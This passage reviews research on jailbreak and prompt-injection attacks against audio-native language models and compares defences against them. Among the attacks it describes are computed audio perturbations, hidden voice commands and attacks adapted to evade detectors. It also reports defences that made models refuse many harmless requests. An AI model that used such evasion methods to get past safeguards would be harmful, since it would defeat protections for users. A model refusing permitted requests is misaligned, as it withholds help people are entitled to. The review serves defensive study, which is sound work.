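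Zhang, Mi and colleagues attribute the transfer to directions of change that different encoders share. On HuBERT, their full attack produced a word error rate of 192%, a single direction common to their surrogate encoders produced 155%, and the attack without that direction produced 26%. This is consistent with the poor transfer of jailbreak perturbations, because encoders may have similar weaknesses, but an attacker who wants a particular answer also depends on the language model behind the encoder.

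To make the encoder itself more resistant, the researchers trained a tokenizer called ROSETok. It receives noisy speech and learns to produce features like those that Whisper's encoder produces for the clean version. A second version, ROSETok-AAF, also trained on 2,000 sentences altered by T-SemAttack. The researchers connected several tokenizers to a small language model, trained it on clean spoken commands, and tested whether it could still identify what the speaker wanted:

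| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok-Base | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok-AAF | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken resists noise, as designed, but this barely helps against a computed perturbation. ROSETok does much better, with only slightly worse results on clean speech. However, its best result comes from training on the same attack used in the test, and the attacker computed the perturbations on other encoders. An attacker with ROSETok's weights could target it directly. The test also measures whether the model understands commands, so it doesn't show whether the tokenizer would stop a jailbreak.

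### Masking, transfer and playback

Attacks on audio-native models still fit perturbations to human hearing, but most don't use the masking threshold. AdvWave's perturbations imitate street noise, and AudioHijack's imitate an echo. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison because Eisenhofer and colleagues had found that simple filtering removes masked perturbations. T-SemAttack uses the threshold, but only as one penalty among others. Its perturbations are 16 to 18 dB below the speech, far louder than SpeechGuard's, and the researchers describe the result as acceptable to listeners, which is weaker than calling it inaudible. An attacker also can't use T-SemAttack to choose the model's answer. None of these studies combines a masked perturbation, a chosen answer from an audio-native model and a listening test like the one Qin and colleagues ran.

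There is also little evidence that attacks work without access to the weights. The best results against a model with secret weights and no published relative are the 13% to 34% on GPT-4o-Audio, using a sound that the user could hear. Perturbations that transferred well either targeted a close relative of the model they were computed on or only garbled the speech.

Nearly all the evidence for attacks played through air comes from AudioJailbreak. The other attacks designed to produce a specific answer sent audio files directly to the model, which is realistic for an uploaded video or a voice message but not for a loudspeaker in someone's kitchen. AudioJailbreak worked when played in a room by using sounds that people could hear, the same trade-off that Qin and colleagues faced in 2019.

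## Defences and what they cost

In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* described how the company protected its first audio-native voice product. OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and the spoken answer, and blocked the response if either contained harmful language. The company also found that refusals learned from text carried over well to speech. Noise, echoes and poor recordings seemed to make the model's safety behaviour less reliable, though the card's evidence for this is only anecdotal.

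Checking both transcripts should stop many attacks that state a harmful request in an unusual voice. The transcripts contain less of the evidence when the harm depends on how several sounds combine. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* tested such recordings, which mixed harmful and harmless material through overlapping voices, conversations or background sounds. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety guardrails fully enabled.

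Each kind of safeguard has blind spots. The table shows what each could catch in principle.

| Defence | Altered delivery | Hidden voice command | Computed perturbation | Trained trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone and signal checks | no | ultrasound, mainly | sometimes | only an added sound |
| Source separation | no | if the user is also speaking | no | no |
| Transcript filter | if the words are harmful | if the words are harmful | if the words are harmful | if the words are harmful |
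| Audio classifier | if trained for it | if trained for it | if trained for it | if trained for it |
| Changes to activations | possibly | not if the wording is harmless | yes | possibly |
| Safety training | if it covers the voice | not if the wording is harmless | partly | may erase it |
| Output filter | yes | if the answer is harmful | if the answer is harmful | if the answer is harmful |
| Confirmation before an action | no | yes, for actions | yes, for actions | yes, for actions |

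### Checking the microphone and the signal

Ultrasonic commands leave physical traces that defences can detect. EarArray, by Wang and colleagues, compares how much a sound weakens between several microphones on one device. Ultrasound fades differently from an audible voice, so the comparison can reveal an ultrasonic command. MicGuard looks for remnants of the ultrasonic carrier and for distortions in the recovered speech. Both depend on the device's hardware, and neither helps with an uploaded file that contains a computed perturbation.

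Many perturbations are fragile, so a defender can distort an audio file slightly and check whether the model's output changes. WaveGuard does this for speech recognisers by comparing transcripts. An audio-native model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities behind the answer instead. They tested four of WaveGuard's distortions on AudioHijack, their attack that hides a perturbation in an echo. Given one altered and one clean recording, the detector would have identified the altered one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

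Masking some of the audio tokens worked better. With $p$ as the model's output probabilities before masking and $q$ as those after, the warning score was

$$D = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This score would have picked the altered recording 71% to 85% of the time, depending on how much the researchers masked. But at the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of clean recordings. A service that processes mostly honest recordings couldn't tolerate that many false alarms.

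### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues designed a defence for commands that play while the user is talking. It splits the recording into two tracks, computes a numerical voiceprint for each, and measures their similarity:

$$s = \frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

The system blocks the request if the second track is loud enough, $s$ is low enough to suggest a different speaker, and a speech recogniser finds meaningful words in that track. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. The table gives attack success rates averaged over eleven models, and the last column shows how much of the original success rate remained.

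| Disguise | Before | After | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster speech | 42.32% | 20.36% | 48% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.55% | 33.95% | 42% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% | 40% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% | 33% |
| Pulse | 75.50% | 25.09% | 33% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% | 13% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% | 10% |
| Spectral inversion | 7.59% | 0.68% | 9% |
| Spectral scramble | 32.95% | 2.32% | 7% |
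| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% | 3% |

The average fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. The defence did worst on faster speech, DolphinAttack and foreign-language commands. Faster speech and foreign-language commands leave the attacker's voice fairly natural, and DolphinAttack may too if the simulated microphone recovered it cleanly. These results are disappointing because a speaker check ought to handle a natural second voice well.

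The 33.95% success rate for DolphinAttack is also hard to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues say elsewhere, that the system detected more than 80% of several kinds of attack and did especially well on DolphinAttack. If it had blocked 80% of those recordings, at most 20% could have succeeded.

False alarms depended heavily on the surroundings. Out of 200 harmless instructions in each setting, the system wrongly blocked none in a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where several people were talking. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a device in such a meeting would raise about 350 false alarms for each real attack.

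The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this would be a burden. They did not test an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice, which would make the two voiceprints match. A perturbation hidden in a single speaker's recording would also get through, because the recording has no second voice to separate.

### Filters and prompts on ten models

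Feng and colleagues compared ten open models and repeated every attack with two defences. One was VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that examines the recording before the model answers. The other was a cautionary system prompt. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, with the benign refusal rate in the last row.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
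| Plain speech | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Acoustic variation, any of 20 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Signal edits, any of 20 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield nearly eliminated explicit jailbreaks but had almost no effect on attacks that used acoustic variation. Most of the recordings in that second group were translations, so the classifier may have failed because of the language rather than the voice. However, it also did little against signal edits, which kept the English words.

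Any filter is easier to get past with repeated attempts. Suppose a filter catches 80% of working attack recordings and judges each one independently. It would let a single recording through 20% of the time, but at least one of five 67% of the time. The effect may be smaller in practice because versions of the same request resemble each other. A developer could also reduce it by blocking users after several suspicious attempts, but tests that score each recording separately don't measure the benefit of blocking.

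VoiceShield gave little protection against acoustic variation, yet it blocked about one in six of the harmless requests that the models had previously answered. Blocking a random one in six of the attacker's requests, in every version of each, would have reduced the attack success rate more than VoiceShield did, from 45.8% to about 38%.

The defensive prompt was far more effective against both kinds of repeated attack, but it made the models refuse more than a third of the harmless requests that they had answered before. The test had 200 requests, half of them harmless, and the prompt reduced the number that all ten models answered from 23 to 2. It still reduced successful attacks by much more than refusing a random third of requests would have, so it helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

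Neither defence was slow. VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds to check a recording and saved time when it blocked one, because the model didn't have to answer. The prompt also saved time by shortening responses. Feng and colleagues warn that such savings can come from the model refusing sooner rather than working more efficiently.

These attacks were not designed to evade either defence. VoiceShield's results therefore don't show how well it would handle an attacker who could query it and search for recordings that it accepts.

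### Classifiers that judge sound as well as words

*AudioGuard* (2026) argues that converting harmful text into speech barely tests an audio safeguard, because a transcript filter can already judge the words. A safeguard should also be able to judge who is speaking and what else is audible. Using a general audio-native model as the safeguard can be expensive, and the results can depend on how its instructions are worded. Such models also often apply safety concepts developed for text. According to Wang and colleagues, AudioGuard therefore combines a detector that examines the waveform with a separate check of the content against written policies.

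Feng and colleagues describe SALMONN-Guard, a fine-tuned multimodal model that examines speech, other sounds and text together. When it identifies a harmful combination, it writes a prompt to make the main model refuse. This could catch a harmless typed question that refers to something harmful in a recording. It would be less useful against an ordinary command in a stranger's voice, because "Send my location to this number" isn't harmful if the phone's owner says it.

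Qian and Li tested a guard called Pro-Guard against their six deliveries on Qwen2-Audio. It combines a risk score for the words, a check for unusual prosody, and signs of risk in the model's response. The full version needs the model's output probabilities, while the lighter version works through an ordinary interface. Qian and Li compared both with three existing methods:

| Defence | Requests broken by any delivery | Harmless emotional speech refused | Delay |
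|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | – | – |
| Added noise | 14.7% | 8.4% | 50 ms |
| Immune, adapted for audio | 12.6% | 4.6% | 350 ms |
| SmoothGuard, adapted for audio | 9.5% | 4.0% | 420 ms |
| Pro-Guard-Lite | 6.3% | 2.8% | 180 ms |
| Pro-Guard-Full | 3.2% | 2.0% | 280 ms |

Removing the text check weakened Pro-Guard more than removing the prosody check. This makes sense because every attack contains the full harmful request, while a prosody detector has to distinguish attackers who sound frightened from people who are just frightened.

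Added noise helped a surprising amount, given that a panicked voice still sounds panicked through noise. Some of the apparent protection may have come only from the noise making the requests harder for the model to understand.

When attackers adapted to Pro-Guard, their success rate rose from low single digits to the low teens. Qian and Li call the results pilot evidence. Llama Guard 3 was part of Pro-Guard-Lite and also one of the three judges that scored the attacks, so the defence probably looks somewhat better than it would with an independent judge. The results for the two versions differ by only about three of the 95 requests.

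### Replacing or steering internal states

A defence inside the model could restore a refusal without having to recognise every kind of attack. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, started by computing perturbations that made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79.5% of 246 harmful spoken questions. It had refused all of them in clean speech. They then measured how much the perturbation $\delta$ changed the activation $A_i$ of each neuron:

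$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sequence. SPIRIT finds the neurons whose activations changed most and replaces those activations with the values from a clean recording. In practice the defender has no clean recording, so they run the audio through a noise-removal program and use the model's activations on the result.

SPIRIT reports up to 99% protection with almost no loss of usefulness, but the two results come from different conditions. The protection tests used activations from the original, unperturbed recording, which a real defender wouldn't have, while the usefulness tests used a denoised version. The results therefore don't show how well the practical version, which relies on denoised audio, stops attacks. It might do well, because the denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of them.

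| Defence | Words wrong, clear speech | Words wrong, harder speech | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Weakest added noise | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Strongest added noise | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| SPIRIT, 5% of language model neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

SPIRIT therefore gives better answers than plain denoising, but it hasn't been shown to protect better. It triples the computation, and the denoiser adds more. The attackers had the model's weights but computed their perturbations without the defence in place, so the study didn't test attacks designed to get around the defence. SPIRIT also isn't designed to neutralise a panicked voice or a persuasive story, both of which survive denoising.

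Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, use a perturbation as the defence. They compute one fixed change $\delta$ to the mel spectrogram that makes a refusal $y$ more likely across many attacked recordings $x$:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log P\big(y\mid \mathrm{mel}(x)+m\odot\delta\big)\right]\qquad\text{with}\qquad \max|m\odot\delta|\le\epsilon$$

The mask $m$ limits the change to a few frequency bands. To choose them, the researchers calculated how strongly each band $f$ affected refusal, $g_f^{\text{safe}}$, and transcription, $g_f^{\text{words}}$. They kept the bands with the highest ratio:

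$$\frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{words}}+\varepsilon}$$

ALMGuard adds the same change to every recording, so it needs no retraining and hardly any extra computation. It reduced the average success rate of attacks designed for audio models to 4.6% across four models. On Qwen2-Audio, the AdvWave attack succeeded 3.1% of the time. Jin and colleagues also report good results against unseen and adaptive attacks, and no noticeable loss on two benchmarks of ordinary use.

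ALMGuard's experiments are better evidence that it works against unseen attacks than its theorem is. With 95% confidence, the theorem bounds the average loss on new attacks at the average on $n$ training examples plus $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 0.04 for 1,000 examples on a scale from 0 to 1. But the theorem applies to a perturbation chosen independently of those examples, and ALMGuard fits its perturbation to them. The theorem also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the training attacks, whereas an attacker can deliberately choose something different.

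*SARSteer* instead pushes the model's internal state towards refusal while it answers. It responds to two problems. Steering directions taken from text models failed on speech because the two kinds of input produced very different activations, and defensive prompts made models refuse harmless speech. According to Feng and colleagues, SARSteer finds a refusal direction $r$ by comparing the model's states for harmful requests with and without added refusal wording. It then removes the parts of $r$ associated with harmless speech. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of unit length that describe harmless speech, a standard way to do this is

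$$r' = r-UU^\top r,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha r'$$

where $h$ is the internal state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The claim that text directions fail on speech seems to conflict with Foo and Lee's finding that one worked almost as well on speech in Qwen2.5-Omni. But Foo and Lee were removing refusals, not adding them, and models may differ in how closely they align speech with text.

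The most recent of these defences, *AEGIS* (September 2026), intervenes only when it detects a risk. Liao, Chiu and colleagues found that when attacks succeeded, a model's middle layers often still held information about the risk, but later layers failed to turn it into a refusal. Models often underuse information about tone in the same way. AEGIS uses a detector in the middle layers to switch on small added networks that encourage refusal. Across six models and three sets of attacks, AEGIS cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

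Detecting attacks from a model's internal signals works less well once attackers learn to suppress those signals. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the shift in attention that AudioHijack causes. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. When they changed the attack to weaken the shift, the classifier caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate before detection fell by no more than ten percentage points.

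### Safety training

Some delivery attacks are thought to work because calm speech dominates safety training. Training a model on harmful requests in many voices would address that. Feng and colleagues describe several approaches, including training on computed perturbations and using synthetic internal representations to reduce the need for recorded speech. They note that such training is expensive and needs a lot of data.

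Safety fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious. Yang, Qu and colleagues report in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that it is hard to improve safety with ordinary fine-tuning without causing unnecessary refusals. If most angry or frightened recordings in the training data contain harmful requests, a model may learn to refuse anyone who sounds upset. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same voice would remove that correlation.

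Safety training offers little protection against a stranger's command that would be acceptable from the user, because refusing commands based on their content doesn't identify who gave them.

### Checking answers and confirming actions

An output filter can block a harmful answer however the attack produced it. But a voice product may speak part of the answer before the filter finishes checking it, and waiting for a thorough check can delay the reply.

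Prompt injections are harder to detect because the output may look ordinary. Chen and colleagues asked a model to compare its own answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This check caught only 28% of AudioHijack attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of clean recordings. It worked better on openly malicious answers than on false claims that the model couldn't hear or help, which resemble normal refusals. On Voxtral Mini, giving the model examples of injections beforehand reduced most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points.

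Asking the user to confirm important actions avoids some of these difficulties. AudioHijack's attack to steal calendar entries succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, compared with 83% on Phi-4-multimodal and 95% on Ultravox, probably because of Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation. Since the attack still succeeded more often than not, a developer should enforce confirmation outside the model rather than rely on the model to ask.

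Confirming a request with a button on a locked screen is safer than confirming it aloud, because an attacker who can play a hidden command may also be able to play a hidden "yes". If a system asks for confirmation too often, people may start approving requests without reading them. Confirmation does nothing against a jailbreak, since the user wants the harmful answer.

Wang and colleagues describe stricter controls from research on text agents. One system, CaMeL, works out the permitted steps from the user's trusted request, so that instructions found later in a document can't add other steps. But a voice agent may receive the trusted request and the attack through the same microphone, so it must establish who spoke before it can decide which request to trust. Wang and colleagues find that existing controls rarely use information about who spoke.

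### Should a system discard tone?

Transcribing the audio first gives a strong guarantee against changes in how words are spoken, because a language model that receives only text can't respond to the voice. The guarantee holds as long as the recogniser gets the words right.

Transcribing audio before passing it to a text model doesn't protect against hidden words. Text models followed the transcribed ultrasonic requests in *Sirens' Whisper*, and a perturbation can make a speech recogniser write a different sentence from the one spoken. Transcription also doesn't protect against narrative framing.

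Transcribing speech before the model processes it also removes information that a safe answer may need. A child and an adult who ask how to mend a lamp produce the same transcript, so a text model can't tell that the child needs an adult's help. VoxSafeBench showed that current audio-native models often miss such vocal cues anyway, which weakens the case for keeping the cues unless developers can teach models to use them.

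Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, provide evidence that models can learn to take a speaker's voice into account when answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio on 9,000 synthetic recordings. Each sentence appeared in two contrasting voices, such as a child's and an adult's, with a suitable answer for each. They trained only the first 15 of 28 layers, because information about the voice was strongest in the first seven and the models processed meaning mainly in the next eight. They also added a classifier during training to identify the relevant cue.

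They then tested 70 questions in children's voices, on subjects such as knives, fires and medicines:

| Model | Suitable answers before | Suitable answers after | General helpfulness before | General helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.14% | 97.14% | 73.42 | 72.34 |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.29% | 98.57% | 76.91 | 76.06 |

On a wider test with equal numbers of child and adult recordings, about 97% of the models' answers suited the speaker, so the models had not simply started treating everyone as a child. They did worse on emotion, where Qwen2.5-Omni gave suitable answers in 74.5% of cases and Kimi-Audio in 80.5%.

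The results for child voices may not hold for real children, because the test voices apparently came from the same 11 synthetic child voices as the training data. When Yang and colleagues tested new speakers in a separate gender test, Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 96.5% to 68.5%, though Qwen2.5-Omni still reached 92%. They didn't test whether the training made either model easier to jailbreak. An attacker could have more influence over a model that relies more on the voice, for example if a child uses software to sound older.

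A developer could limit that influence by letting tone make the system more cautious but never less. One way is to assess each request twice, once from the transcript and once from the audio, and refuse if either assessment calls for it. If $p_T$ and $p_A$ are the chances that a harmful request passes each assessment, and $b_T$ and $b_A$ are the benign refusal rates, then

$$P(\text{harmful request passes})\le\min(p_T,p_A),\qquad P(\text{harmless request refused})\le b_T+b_A$$

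If a system answered only requests that passed separate assessments of the transcript and the audio, a change of voice that left the transcript the same could not make a harmful request more likely to pass than it would be on the transcript alone. However, harmless requests would be refused if either assessment wrongly flagged them.

A developer can also transcribe the words and add a short label from a fixed list, such as "the speaker sounds like a child". Yang and colleagues note that early systems for responding to tone used such labels. VoxSafeBench suggests that labels could help, since Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately to a child more than twice as often when the text stated the cue. A label can be wrong, and an attacker can try to change it, but the developer can log it and decide which answers it may affect. Neither arrangement shows whether a command came from the user, so an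 agent that can send money or messages would still need a separate check on who gave the command.
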